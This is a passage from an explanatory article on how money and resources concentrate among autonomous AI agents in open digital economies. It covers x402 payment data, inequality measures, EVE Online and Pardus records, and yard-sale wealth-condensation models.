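# Resource concentration among autonomous AI agents in open digital economies

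## Agent economies, game economies and how concentration is measured

Resource concentration among autonomous AI agents occurs when a few participants in a digital economy come to hold most of its money, computing power or goods. An agent is a software system, usually running on a language model, that can take economic actions such as comparing offers, paying, selling and keeping a balance without step-by-step human instruction. Each agent has an owner, the person, firm or system that controls it and keeps its gains, and one owner may control thousands of agents. Many digital economies also have an operator, such as a game company or a platform, which writes the rules and keeps the ledger, the full record of holdings and transfers. An economy is open when newcomers can enter it freely and participants can trade its assets among themselves.

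Some concentration follows from ordinary differences in skill, luck and effort. Runaway concentration is more serious because holding more makes a participant gain faster, so the gap widens even between participants of equal skill. Researchers study this process in mathematical models, experiments with language-model agents and public records of automated trading on blockchains. The longest record comes from online games, whose operators have fought hoarders, cartels and cheats for nearly three decades.

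### What an agent economy is

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent economy, or "sandbox economy", as a set of linked digital markets where AI agents transact with one another. In one example, two people's personal assistants try to book the same holiday room for the same date through a third agent that handles the accommodation. One user cares most about being near the beach, the other about public transport. Each assistant knows its user's preferences and the other errands waiting. If one assistant gives way, the second pays it compensation in a currency that the agents use, and the first can spend that money later on a request that matters more to its user.

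Once the assistants have balances, some can build up larger ones than others. Tomašev and colleagues point to early evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users. They also expect agents to bargain so often that small advantages could add up faster than they do between people.

"Virtual Agent Economies" classifies agent economies by origin and permeability. An economy's origin may be intentional, as when researchers build one for an experiment, or emergent, as when many firms deploy agents that begin to trade with each other. Permeability is the extent to which the economy and the outside world can affect each other. An offline simulation is intentional and nearly sealed. Agents that pay each other in dollar-backed tokens on a public blockchain form an emergent and highly permeable economy. A live online game lies somewhere between, since a company designed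 it but players sell its goods for real money, with or without the company's permission.

Permeability affects concentration because it lets wealth move both into and out of an agent economy. The owner of an agent that corners the market can spend the gains elsewhere, and an owner who is already rich can buy a strong position at the start. Neither is possible in a sealed economy. Tomašev and colleagues expect emergent, permeable agent economies to arise by default. They argue that an economy's permeability depends on the choices of everyone who connects to it, so keeping it partly sealed is a collective action problem. They suggest a special currency for agents as partial insulation, but concede that a fully sealed agent economy would be useless.

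### How much agents trade today

The best public evidence comes from x402, a payment protocol that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in May 2025. A program requests data or a service from a server, the server returns a price, and the program repeats the request with a signed authorisation to pay. An intermediary called the facilitator then pays the network fee and records the payment on a blockchain that anyone can read. Nearly all payments use USDC, a token worth one US dollar.

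Several counts of these payments appeared in 2026. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), written for the analytics company TRM Labs, covers three blockchains. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is a census of Base, the blockchain that carries most of the activity, and *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures a single month there. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* gives a total after the company's own adjustments. The newest count comes from another analytics company, Chainalysis, and Grigera Naón (2026) reported it in October in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*.

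| Count | Period | Blockchains | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hodge | May 2025 to September 2026 | Base, Solana, Polygon | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
| Ling and colleagues | 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026 | Base | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Visa | from May 2025 | mostly Base | 109.6 million | $15.0 million |
| Jin and colleagues | 30 days to early August 2026 | Base | 11.6 million | $0.64 million |
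| Grigera Naón, on Chainalysis | mid-2025 to third quarter of 2026 | Base | over 138 million | not reported |

None of these totals measures trade by AI agents, because the protocol does not require the payer to be one. Any script can send the same requests and leave the same record. Hodge therefore excluded payments from an address to itself, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten distinct buyers. This removed about half the value and left $25.62 million that looked like commerce.

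Hodge applied a loose test and a strict one to that remainder. The loose test accepted any payer whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in amount. The strict test also required activity sustained over months, and either an entry in a public registry of agents or payments to more than one seller. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of the commerce passed, or roughly $154,000 to $1.9 million over about sixteen months. Hodge accepts that the result may be too low, because an agent that buys the same data feed every hour pays the same price each time and would count as a script. Even if every dollar of the screened commerce came from agents, the average would be only about $1.6 million a month.

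Ling and colleagues grouped wallets into clusters, mainly by tracing which ones had received their starting funds from the same source, and then checked whether each payment left its cluster. In 21.2% of payments, a wallet paid itself or the money circulated in a closed loop. A further 63.8% passed between wallets in the same cluster. In the largest such cluster, a single funder supplied 337 wallets with $40 or $50 each. Those wallets made 31.6 million payments into one hub, and 98% of the hub's receipts went back to the funder. Ling and colleagues do not call all of this fraud, since a company that holds wallets for its customers could produce a similar pattern. They do show that the payment count is cheap to inflate. Anyone could reproduce all 136.7 million payments for about $356,000 in network fees, which the facilitators would cover. Only $187,861 demonstrably reached a service listed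 in the protocol's public catalogue. The true volume of independent trade lies between that figure and $20.3 million.

Chainalysis interprets the same ledger more favourably. According to Grigera Naón, new wallets in late 2025 held their first deposit for a median of 73 days before spending any of it. By the third quarter of 2026 the median wait was 18 minutes, and about 90% of the active wallets examined received another deposit within 30 days. Developers giving agents a working budget could produce this pattern, but so could an operator whose script funds a fleet of wallets and makes them start paying immediately, so the pattern doesn't show how many of the payers are agents.

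Outsiders also can't count much of the trade between agents. Of the four standards for agents' purchases that Hodge describes, only x402 has its full volume visible on a blockchain. Google, OpenAI and the payment company Stripe have backed others. Stripe's protocol for machine payments settled about $25,000 in its first few weeks, according to Visa. Some agents also trade tokens directly. Jin and colleagues sampled 605 wallets linked to agent services and found that 445 had sent transactions in 2026. About 15% of those transactions were trades on decentralised exchanges.

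The visible agent economy is therefore small, young and full of owners paying themselves. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) go further in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, arguing that no true society of AI agents exists yet. Their definition requires agents with their own objectives, shared rules, real autonomy, and a large population that interacts over time. They list resource concentration among the behaviours that may emerge once all four are present. They do not consider conventional trading algorithms autonomous, because these only carry out strategies that firms have written, so they see the market as a society of firms.

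### Measures of concentration

Suppose ten agents share 100 units of a resource. In a lone-giant economy, nine agents hold 5 units each and one holds 55. In a two-class economy, five agents hold 1 unit each and five hold 19 each.

The most familiar measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when all hold the same, towards 1, when one participant holds everything. To compute it, add up the gaps between every pair of agents and divide by the square of the number of agents times the average holding:

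G = (sum of gaps over all pairs) / (n² × mean)

In the lone-giant economy, nine pairs of agents differ by 50 units and the other pairs do not differ, so the gaps total 450. In the two-class economy, 25 pairs differ by 18 units, so the gaps also total 450. With ten agents and an average of 10 units, the divisor is 1,000, so both economies have a Gini of 0.45.

Most people would nevertheless regard them as very different places. One agent in the lone-giant economy can outbid all the others combined. Nobody in the two-class economy can do so without allies. Other measures pick up the difference:

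| Measure | Lone-giant economy | Two-class economy |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Share of the largest holder | 55% | 19% |
| Herfindahl index | 0.325 | 0.181 |
| Fewest holders with more than half | 1 | 3 |

The top-k share is the fraction of the total held by the k largest holders; the table gives it for k = 1. It is easy to understand and bears directly on market power, but it does not depend on how the rest is divided. The top-1 share would still be 55% if one rival held the other 45% and the remaining eight agents held nothing.

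The Herfindahl index is the sum of the squares of all the shares. For the lone-giant economy, that is nine times 0.05² plus 0.55², or 0.325. The index would be 0.1 with ten equal holders and 1 with one holder of everything. Competition authorities usually work with percentages, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Squaring gives large shares most of the weight, so the index suits questions about market power but is a poor guide to conditions among the poorest. The last row of the table is the Nakamoto coefficient, a measure common in blockchain research. It changes only in whole steps, so a large holder can grow a good deal without affecting it.

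Concentration is harder to measure in an open economy because anyone can create accounts. Suppose ten agents hold 10 units each and somebody opens ninety empty accounts. The Gini rises from 0 to 0.9 although no resource has moved, while the Herfindahl index stays at 0.1. Splitting one owner's holdings across accounts can hide concentration, which is a worse error for anyone looking for it. If the giant in the lone-giant economy spreads its 55 units evenly over eleven accounts, the ledger contains twenty accounts with 5 units each. The Gini is then 0 and the largest account holds 5% of the units, although one owner still controls 55%.

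Any measure of concentration has to count owners, but a public ledger generally lists only accounts. In the x402 records, Ling and colleagues found that the top 112 wallets accounted for half of all payments on Base. When they traced the wallets to their operators, the number fell to 3. Among facilitators, a single one handled 63.5% of the payments, a share that alone would put the Herfindahl index above 4,000 out of 10,000. Calculated across the facilitators' 129 blockchain addresses, however, the index was only 292, which would normally suggest a competitive market.

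Ling and colleagues report Gini coefficients above 0.98 for payments sent, payments received and value transferred over 280 days. These figures describe flows rather than holdings. A wallet that passes the same dollar round a loop a million times will rank near the top without owning more than a dollar, so the figures are not evidence that a few agents have become rich.

Every measure so far describes a single period. Rank persistence is the correlation between participants' wealth ranks at two dates. In the lone-giant economy, rank persistence over a year is 1 if the same agent still holds 55 units and about −0.1 if another agent has taken its place, although the Gini and the Herfindahl index are unchanged in both cases. The first result suggests that the richest agent is entrenched, and the second that chance decides who is richest each year. However, rank persistence does not depend on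 the size of the gaps between holdings, so ten agents with almost equal holdings can also score 1 if they stay in order. Researchers can compute it only for participants present at both dates, which leaves out everyone who went broke and left.

### Faucets and sinks

In game design, a faucet is a point at which the operator's rules create money or goods, such as a coin reward for defeating a monster. A sink is a point at which the rules destroy them, such as a repair fee that nobody receives. Trade between participants does neither, so the money supply at the end of a day equals the supply at the start, plus the day's flow from faucets, minus the day's flow into sinks.

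If the faucets run faster than the sinks, the money supply grows and prices tend to rise. The effect on concentration depends on which agents can most easily collect the new money and which pay into the sinks. In the lone-giant economy, a flat fee of 1 unit per agent leaves nine agents with 4 units and one with 54, raising the Gini from 0.45 to 0.50. A 10% charge on every balance would remove the same 10 units in total but leave the Gini unchanged. An operator can also try to avoid open-ended faucets, as the designers of Ultima Online did with a fixed stock of recycled resources, until hoarding caused the recycling to break down.

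The x402 economy has no operator that controls its money supply. Dollars enter when a developer funds a wallet and leave when a seller cashes out. New money therefore comes from someone's funds outside the economy, which limits how far lessons about inflation in games apply.

### What games can and cannot show

Large online games are useful evidence because their operators hold complete ledgers, often with login and payment records that help connect accounts to the people behind them. Researchers have measured a Gini coefficient for EVE Online, a space game in which players run most of the economy. Operators can also change a rule overnight and observe the effects, which no government can do with a national economy. These changes are rarely clean experiments, because they usually coincide with others and apply to everyone at once, but the records from before and after are unusually detailed.

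Players also cheat persistently. They duplicate items, run many accounts, form cartels and sell currency on black markets. A remedy that still works after years of this has been tested harder than one that worked in a simulation with well-behaved participants. Game economies also have long histories. EVE Online has run since 2003, with thousands of players in a single shared universe, so slow processes such as the entrenchment of a rich alliance have had time to develop.

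Human players differ from agents in some important ways. Most people play for fun. They give money to friends, lose expensive ships in unprofitable wars, and stop collecting when they are bored. An agent instructed to maximise its balance has no such reasons to stop. People also sleep, go to work and eventually quit, which slows accumulation without any action by the game's operator. Agents can trade all day for as long as someone pays for their computing. The game record is therefore likely to understate how quickly concentration could grow among agents. It is less misleading about automated accounts, which some players have long used to play on their behalf.

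Game operators can also confiscate a fortune, reverse a trade or close an account without going to court, because their terms of service typically make all in-game currency and items the company's property. Nobody has that range of powers on a public blockchain, although the issuer of a token such as USDC can freeze particular addresses. A remedy that relied on confiscation in a game may therefore not be available elsewhere. Game companies also aim to keep players playing and paying rather than to make them equal, and a dominant alliance can make for good stories. Persistent inequality in a game therefore does not prove that its operator tried and failed to reduce it.

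### The DeepMind and Fenris partnership

One project could eventually put AI agents into an economy with a long record of human activity. In May 2026 CCP Games, the Icelandic studio behind EVE Online, became independent of its parent company Pearl Abyss and renamed itself Fenris Creations. At the same time it announced a research partnership with Google DeepMind, under which DeepMind tests models in an offline version of the game on a local server. Google also took a minority stake in the studio. In *A New Era*, the studio's letter to players, DeepMind's Alexandre Moufarek called the game "a one-of-a-kind simulation" for testing general-purpose AI.

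Moufarek and Bolton (2026), in *From Atari to EVE Online*, describe the plan from DeepMind's side. They are interested in EVE Online because it requires continual learning, very long-term memory, planning over months or years, and negotiation, trade and other dealings with many participants. The research starts in the offline copy, away from live players, then moves to EVE Frontier, a related game with programmable structures, to study how people and agents can share a persistent world. DeepMind would consider bringing agents into the live EVE Online only once the agents' capabilities are mature.

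The stated aims do not include studying wealth concentration, but the offline copy would suit that purpose. Researchers could populate it with agents whose owners they know, run the same starting position under different rules, and compare the results with two decades of human play. This would help separate the effects of EVE's rules from those of its players' habits. The EVE Frontier stage could show how people fare in the same economy as agents, but its prospects are less certain. Kerr (2026), in *Eve Online developer Fenris is cutting jobs across Reykjavík and London*, reported company-wide layoffs on 30 November 2026, weeks after Fenris had reduced the EVE Frontier development team.

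## How fair trades alone can concentrate wealth

Wealth can concentrate in an economy where all traders are equally skilled and no trade favours either side. The simplest demonstration is the yard-sale model, which Anirban Chakraborti proposed in 2002 and the science writer Brian Hayes named soon afterwards. The model has no production, consumption or choice, but it isolates a cause of concentration that could operate among AI agents even if they all ran on the same language model and had the same information.

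### A fair bet on the poorer agent's wealth

The model repeatedly picks two agents at random, puts a fixed fraction of the poorer one's wealth at stake, and flips a fair coin to decide which of them gets it. Total wealth never changes. *Oligarchy as a Phase Transition* (Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and colleagues, 2017) interprets the stake as a pricing mistake, in which two agents mean to exchange goods of equal value, but one misjudges and the other gains the difference. The poorer agent's wealth limits the stake because traders rarely risk everything they own in one transaction.

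Suppose the stake is 20%, and an agent with 100 units trades twice with an agent that has 1,000. Each trade multiplies the poorer agent's wealth by 1.2 or 0.8, which gives four equally likely results:

| Poorer agent's luck | Poorer agent ends with | Richer agent ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Two wins | 144 | 956 |
| A win, then a loss | 96 | 1,004 |
| A loss, then a win | 96 | 1,004 |
| Two losses | 64 | 1,036 |
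| Average | 100 | 1,000 |

Neither agent gains on average, but the poorer one ends below 100 in three cases out of four, because a win and a loss together leave it with 96% of its starting wealth (1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96). The richer agent stakes the same number of units, but this is only about 2% of its wealth, so it can survive a much longer run of losses.

The effect compounds. If a poor agent keeps trading with much richer partners, fifty wins and fifty losses leave it with 0.96⁵⁰, or about 13%, of its original wealth. It needs at least 56 wins in 100 trades to come out ahead, and the chance of that is about 14%. The few agents that come out ahead can gain a lot, which keeps the average up. Sixty wins, for example, multiply an agent's wealth by about 7.5.

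Expected wealth, the average over every possible run of luck, never changes in this model. But the poorer agent's typical wealth, the median outcome, falls by about 4% with every two trades. Each agent has only one run of luck, so typical wealth is the better guide to what will probably happen to it. At a stake of β, a win and a loss leave the poorer agent with 1 − β² of what it had, so the fraction it loses grows with the square of the stake.

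### Why one agent ends with everything

*A new probabilistic analysis of the yard-sale model* (Börgers and Greengard, 2023) gives a short proof that one agent eventually owns everything, using the sum of the squared wealth shares, known as the Herfindahl index. Suppose ten agents each hold a tenth of the wealth, and two of them trade with 20% of each one's wealth at stake. Their shares become 0.12 and 0.08, which raises their contribution to the index from 0.0200 to 0.0208 whoever wins. When the partners have unequal wealth, a single trade can lower the index, but the expected change is always positive. It equals twice the square of the stake, with the stake measured as a share of total wealth.

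The index cannot exceed 1, so the total of these expected increases is limited however long trading continues, and the stakes must shrink towards zero. Each stake is a fraction of the poorer partner's wealth, and every pair of agents keeps meeting, so the stakes can vanish only if at most one agent has wealth left.

The winner is random, and each agent's chance of ending with everything equals its starting share of the wealth. In the lone-giant economy described earlier, the giant starts with 55 of the 100 units and has a 55% chance of winning, while each of the other nine agents has a 5% chance. Börgers and Greengard show that these odds stay the same even if some agents are more cautious and always stake less than others when they are the poorer partner.

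When trades are fair, a richer agent's expected gain from each trade is zero, like everyone else's. Its wealth only protects it from ruin. The resulting concentration is not quite runaway, because that would require an agent's odds to improve as it gets richer.

### Redistribution, advantage and the threshold

A flat tax on wealth prevents one agent from ending with everything, provided that the proceeds go back to all agents equally. Any rate above zero is enough, as Börgers and Greengard point out, because every agent then has a small minimum after each round. The rate begins to matter once richer agents have better odds. Boghosian and colleagues call this tilt wealth-attained advantage and combine it with redistribution in one rule. When agent i trades with agent j, its wealth changes by

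Δwᵢ = χβ²(w̄ − wᵢ) + βη × min(wᵢ, wⱼ)

Here w̄ is the average wealth and β is the fraction at stake. The first term is redistribution at rate χ, which moves the agent a small part of the way towards the average. The second term is the bet, with η equal to +1 if agent i wins and −1 if it loses. The advantage ζ enters through the average value of η:

E[η] = ζβ(wᵢ − wⱼ) / w̄

Agent i wins with probability (1 + E[η]) / 2. Two equally rich agents still have even odds, and the bias grows in proportion to the difference in their wealth.

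The outcome depends on which of the two rates is larger. If χ is at least as large as ζ, the richest agent's share of total wealth falls towards zero as the population grows. If χ is smaller than ζ, wealth condenses, and the richest agent holds a share of

1 − χ/ζ

however large the population becomes. Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and Wang (2016), in *The Growth of Oligarchy in a Yard-Sale Model of Asset Exchange*, derived an equation for how this share, c, changes over time:

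dc/dt = c × [ζ(1 − c) − χ]

The richest agent can win only what others still hold, so its rate of gain falls as its share c rises. Redistribution takes wealth from it at a constant rate χ. Its share stops growing when the gains equal the losses, at c = 1 − χ/ζ.

Consider 500 agents with a 1% stake and ζ = 0.2. An agent then wins 51% of its trades with a partner if it is richer than that partner by ten times the average wealth. Suppose first that χ = 0.3, so each trade moves an agent 0.003% of the way towards the average. No agent can then keep a large share of the wealth for long. For example, an agent that held a fifth of all wealth would gain at a rate of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and lose at a rate of 0.3, so its fortune would shrink.

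If χ = 0.05, the richest agent ends with 1 − 0.05/0.2, or 75%, of all wealth, while the other 499 each hold about a quarter of the average. The richest agent wins about 87% of its trades at that point, but its partners have so little to stake that its winnings only just cover what redistribution takes.

The same equation shows how much the speed of trading matters. In the second case, an agent starting with 1% of all wealth needs roughly 287,000 trades to reach half of its final share. At ten trades a day, a rate people might keep up, that would take about 79 years, too slow to worry about. At one trade a second, which agents could keep up, it would take just over three days.

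Boghosian and colleagues checked the formula against simulations of 64 to 512 agents. The richest agent's share followed the predicted curve, with deviations that shrank as the population grew. An economy on the safe side of the threshold can still be very unequal. With χ = 0.01 and no advantage, their fitted formula gives a Gini of about 0.87.

Polk and Boghosian (2020), in *The Nonuniversality of Wealth Distribution Tails Near Wealth Condensation Criticality*, let the redistribution rate vary with wealth and found that only the rate on the very richest determines whether wealth condenses. Debt makes condensation worse. If agents can borrow up to a tenth of the average wealth, the richest agent's share in the second case rises from 75% to 82.5%. Polk and Boghosian also fitted a version of the model to wealth data from fourteen European countries and found all of them close to the threshold.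 They chose χ and ζ to match the data and did not measure either independently, which weakens this evidence.

### Trading on a network

The models so far let any agent trade with any other. Börgers and Greengard (2024) proved in *Local wealth condensation for yard-sale models with wealth-dependent biases* that if some pairs cannot trade, wealth condenses only locally, meaning that some agents become rich while all their trading partners become poor. Two agents can both stay rich only if they cannot trade with each other, because otherwise they keep betting large sums until one of them loses nearly everything. The simulations in *Yard-Sale exchange on networks* (2012) produced the same pattern, and trade then almost stopped because the rich agents' partners had nothing left to stake.

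In *Study of the Extended Yard Sale model of wealth distribution*, Vazquez Von Bibow and Perotti (2025) added redistribution (χ) and wealth-attained advantage (ζ) to random networks. The threshold stayed close to χ = ζ in large networks, but several rich agents could exist beyond it. Their number cannot exceed the size of the largest group of agents in which no two are linked. On a ring, where each agent trades only with its two neighbours, up to half the agents can be rich. In a random network of 1,000 agents where half of all pairs can trade, the limit is no more than about 20. If every pair can trade, the limit is one.

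A sparse network therefore offers some protection against a single dominant agent, but it doesn't protect the poor agents around each rich one. Agents in an open economy are unlikely to have even that limited protection, because they can find a seller in a public directory and pay it within seconds. This is closer to the case where every agent can trade with every other.

Wealthier agents can also attract more links, as in the model in *Does a rising tide lift all boats?* (Kohlrausch and Gonçalves, 2026), where agents form and break links. When the odds favoured the poorer partner only very slightly, the largest fortune in a thousand runs was about 65% of all wealth. It rose to 99.9% when the agents' returns from production also varied a little.

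### Which assumptions matter

An agent concerned with its typical wealth should refuse yard-sale bets of any size, because even fair ones lower it. If every poorer agent refused, wealth would stop condensing, but trade would stop too. If agents care only about expected wealth, neither side has a reason to refuse. That is not true under an earlier rule, in which the loser pays a fraction of its own wealth. *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025) explains that wealth does not condense under this earlier rule because rich agents have far more to lose than poor ones. But no profit-seeking agent would accept those terms with a poorer partner. According to *An H theorem for Boltzmann's equation for the Yard-Sale Model* (2014), Hayes named it the theft-and-fraud model because rich agents would take part only if deceived.

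**Smaller stakes.** Agents can also stake less on each trade, but with a fair coin this only slows condensation. At a 2% stake, a poor agent falls to 13% of its starting wealth after about 5,100 pairs of wins and losses, compared with 50 pairs at a 20% stake. In *Limiting risk to reduce inequality*, Giordano, Cortés and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,000 agents with various caps on the stake. With a fair coin, the Gini coefficient approached 1 under every cap. Delay may be enough for people, and *Scaling in local to global condensation of wealth on sparse networks* (2023) suggests that real economies may not have existed long enough to condense. Delay helps much less among agents that trade every second.

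Caps had a lasting effect once the odds favoured the poorer agent. Giordano and colleagues set that agent's chance of winning at ½ plus f times the ratio of the partners' wealth gap to their combined wealth, where f ranges from 0 to 0.5. At f = 0.1, lower caps permanently lowered the Gini coefficient. Agents that staked about 27% of their wealth did best, while those that regularly staked much more eventually lost everything.

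The bias toward the poorer agent has to be large enough to offset the decline in typical wealth that betting causes. *Wealth condensation in a multiplicative random asset exchange model* (Moukarzel, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2007) uses a simpler version in which the poorer agent wins with the same probability however large the wealth gap is. If each bet stakes 20% of the poorer agent's wealth, that probability has to exceed about 55% for its typical wealth to grow.

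**Stakes that do not depend on wealth.** Many prices are the same for rich and poor agents. A data request may cost one cent whether the buyer holds ten dollars or ten million. If two agents repeatedly bet one unit on a fair coin, a win and a loss cancel exactly, so typical wealth does not shrink as it does in the yard-sale model. Condensation then depends on what happens to an agent that runs out of money. If it can still receive payments, it can recover, and no agent ends up with everything. If it has to leave, agents drop out one by one until only one remains. The yard-sale model therefore fits trading and investment, where the sums at stake tend to grow with capital, better than it fits small payments for services.

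**Gains on both sides.** People usually trade because they value what they receive more than what they give up, and the same should hold for agents that buy useful services. Suppose that, in addition to the 20% bet, each side gains 3% of the poorer agent's wealth from every trade. After a win and a loss, the poorer agent has about 102 units instead of 96, and the richer one has about 1,010. The poorer agent's wealth has grown by 2% and the richer one's by 1%, so the relative gap has narrowed. If the poorer agent trades with a much richer partner, a gain of just over 2% of its own wealth per trade is enough to stop its decline.

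This is probably the strongest objection to applying the model directly to real markets, but it depends on how the two sides divide the gain. If the richer agent takes all of it, the poorer one is back to 96. If they divide it in proportion to their wealth, the gain does not improve their relative positions.

New income can also stop condensation if it does not favour the rich too strongly. In *Simulation of a generalized asset exchange model with economic growth*, Liu, Lubbers and colleagues (2021) added new wealth after each round and divided it in proportion to each agent's wealth raised to a power λ. Every agent receives the same amount when λ = 0, while at λ = 1 an agent with ten times the wealth receives ten times as much, as it would from interest at a single rate.

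The threshold is at λ = 1. Below it, all agents benefited from growth and rank persistence fell to zero over time, so rich and poor agents changed places. At λ = 1 wealth condensed exactly as it would without growth, and above 1 it condensed faster. The change is sharp. At λ = 0.99, with 1% stakes and 10% growth per round, the richest of 1,000 agents held only about twice the average wealth. *Mean-field theory of an asset exchange model with economic growth* (Klein and Lubbers, 2021) derived the same threshold mathematically.

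*Wealth Inequality in Agent-Based Economies* (Villafañe, Giordano and Laguna, 2025) combined this kind of growth with odds that favour the poorer trader. When all agents staked 10% and the tilt f was above about 0.2, how growth was divided had almost no effect on the Gini. At least in these models, the terms of each trade can matter more for inequality than who receives new income.

Liu and colleagues gave equally rich agents equal growth, but Kohlrausch and Gonçalves let each agent's return vary at random. This variation concentrates wealth even if nobody trades, because gains and losses multiply as they do in the yard-sale model. At f = 0.1, the richest 1% held about 20% of all wealth when returns were identical and over 95% when they varied widely. Faster average growth benefited the poorest only when the odds in trade strongly favoured them.

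### The Bouchaud-Mézard model

Random returns are also the source of inequality in the model with which Jean-Philippe Bouchaud and Marc Mézard first described wealth condensation in 2000, as Boghosian and colleagues note. Each agent's wealth changes for two reasons:

dwᵢ/dt = rᵢwᵢ + (payments from others) − (payments to others)

The return rᵢ fluctuates randomly, like the return on an investment. Each agent also pays others a fraction of its wealth, so rich agents spend more than poor ones. The random returns widen the gaps in wealth, and the spending narrows them. If agents spend enough and buy from many partners, even the richest agent's share of total wealth approaches zero as the population grows. Wealth can condense when agents spend little or buy from only a few partners, meaning that a few agents hold a substantial share of the total however large the population is.

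More trade therefore speeds up condensation in the yard-sale model, because each trade is a bet limited by the poorer agent's wealth, but reduces inequality in the Bouchaud-Mézard model, because each trade is a purchase that grows with the buyer's wealth. Rich people tend to spend more than poor people, but an agent instructed to maximise its balance has no reason to spend more as it grows richer, except on things that increase its income. This equalising effect could therefore be much weaker in an agent economy.

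### What would play the part of ζ among agents

Polk and Boghosian give mortgage rates as an example of wealth-attained advantage, since richer borrowers usually pay less interest. An agent's owner could similarly use its balance to get better terms, by paying for a more capable model, more computing time before each negotiation, a faster connection, private data or lower fees. Each of these would contribute to ζ only to the extent that richer agents have more of it. For example, a better model that every agent can afford improves everyone's trading without giving richer agents an advantage.

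The outcome also depends on how the advantage varies with wealth. Boghosian and colleagues assume that it grows smoothly with the gap in wealth, so the richest agent's share rises gradually from zero beyond the threshold. If any richer agent had the same fixed advantage over any poorer one, as in the model by Moukarzel and colleagues, the economy would jump straight to one agent owning everything. An upgrade that costs a lump sum could have an intermediate effect, because only some agents can afford it.

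Most agent economies have no obvious equivalent of χ. Nobody taxes balances in the x402 economy and returns the proceeds to all wallets. The nearest substitute is the repeated deposits that many wallets receive, which can keep poor agents trading and prevent condensation among wallets. But the owners of losing agents pay for those deposits, so condensation could continue among owners while the distribution across wallets appears stable.

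## Why some participants gain more than others

In the yard-sale model, all traders have equal skill and luck determines who gets rich. In a real economy, participants also differ in how long they work, how well they bargain and how many others they can trade with. In records from two online games, human players' wealth was strongly associated with how much time they spent playing or how active they were. Agents can all work around the clock, so other differences are likely to matter more among them.

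### Playing time in EVE Online

Hooper (2020) measured how much wealth everyone who had ever played *EVE Online* held on 26 July 2020. Hooper treated all accounts with the same email address as one player. A player's wealth consisted of their ISK, the game's currency, plus their ships and other items at recent market prices. Hooper valued items with no market price at the cost of their materials, or at zero if players could not build them.

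| | All players | Players with 20 hours or more |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Share of the richest tenth | 98% | 85% |
| Variation in wealth explained by logged-on time (R²) | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Variation in wealth explained by account age (R²) | 0.15 | 0.002 |

The second column is the better guide because the many people who tried the game and left make wealth look more concentrated in the first, as empty accounts would. Players with less than 20 hours held only about 1% of all player wealth. Even without them, wealth was slightly more concentrated than in the world as a whole, where the richest tenth held about 82% by the estimate Hooper cites.

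R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that another accounts for. Hooper calculated it on logarithms, so a high value means playing time predicts roughly how many digits a player's fortune has. Two players with the same hours could still differ several-fold in wealth. Wealth also affects playing time, since rich players have more reason to keep playing.

Account age explained almost none of the variation in wealth among players with at least 20 hours of play, though older accounts should have been richer if early players had taken control of the best resources. Hooper concludes that the game has no clear first-mover advantage. Players typically needed about 120 hours to reach the median wealth of 141 million ISK. An agent that plays continuously would log those hours in five days, while a person playing two hours a day would take two months.

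This is weaker evidence against first-mover advantage than it looks. Someone who joined in 2004 and quit after 30 hours counts as an old player with little money, so including people who left may hide an advantage among those who stayed. A better test would compare the hourly earnings of early and late starters. Hooper also assigned no corporate wealth to players. Corporations, the game's permanent player organisations, held about 12% of the combined total, and players need one to claim territory. The individual figures could therefore miss an early lead in controlling resources.

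Dormant accounts also distort the Gini coefficient, because a fortune stays on the ledger after its owner stops playing. Some rare ships are valued at far less than players pay for them, which probably makes the richest players look poorer than they are. Hooper worked for CCP Games, the game's operator, and so had access to data no outsider had, but the company had an interest in showing that newcomers can catch up.

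### Trade and position in Pardus

Records from a smaller game, Pardus, show in more detail what rich players did. Pardus is a free browser game in which players fly spaceships, build factories and trade. *Behavioral and Network Origins of Wealth Inequality* (Fuchs and Thurner, 2014) uses a record of every action by 40,785 players, timed to the second. The study covers one of the game's three universes from its opening in June 2007 and excludes newcomers and inactive players.

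After 1,200 days, the Gini coefficient in Pardus was 0.65 and the richest tenth of players held half of all wealth. For most players, wealth followed an exponential curve, meaning that the number of players above a given level of wealth fell by a constant factor each time that level rose by a fixed amount. Among the richest few percent, it followed a power law, meaning that the number fell by a constant factor each time the level doubled. Large fortunes are more common under a power law, but Pardus had no equivalent of the extremely rich people in national economies.

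Average wealth in the game grew linearly, whereas it would have accelerated if players' gains had been proportional to what they already owned. The game's rules may help explain this, since each player gets up to 5,000 action points a day to spend on moving, trading and fighting, and can own only a limited number of factories. The Gini coefficient of wealth stayed between 0.63 and 0.68 for most of the period. It fell from 0.67 to 0.65 at Christmas 2008, when thousands of players gave money to poorer ones, but about two-thirds of that drop was reversed within 36 days, so a single round of redistribution did not change the causes of the inequality.

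Early entrants gained faster. Players who joined on the first day added about 41,000 credits a day on average, compared with 27,000 for the most recent group. Fuchs and Thurner considered whether only the most efficient early players had stayed, but including those who left made little difference. They also suggested that early players had taken the best locations and trades, but when they compared players with the same total activity, those with older accounts were very slightly poorer. Early entrants may have done more each day, which would fit the results from EVE Online.

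With activity held constant, wealth correlated most strongly, at about 0.3, with the number of players who traded with someone's factories. Rich players traded with many others, while their partners traded with fewer people and hardly with each other. The rich players were therefore hubs, and possibly brokers between people who had no direct contact. Players who used more of their actions for trade gained more, and those who used more for attacks or messages gained less. Members of alliances, the game's official player groups, earned about 10 credits per action point, compared with 6 for everyone else.

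These are correlations, and in some cases wealth probably causes the behaviour. A rich player can build more factories and so attract more customers, and an alliance may prefer to recruit people who are already successful.

### Better models get better prices

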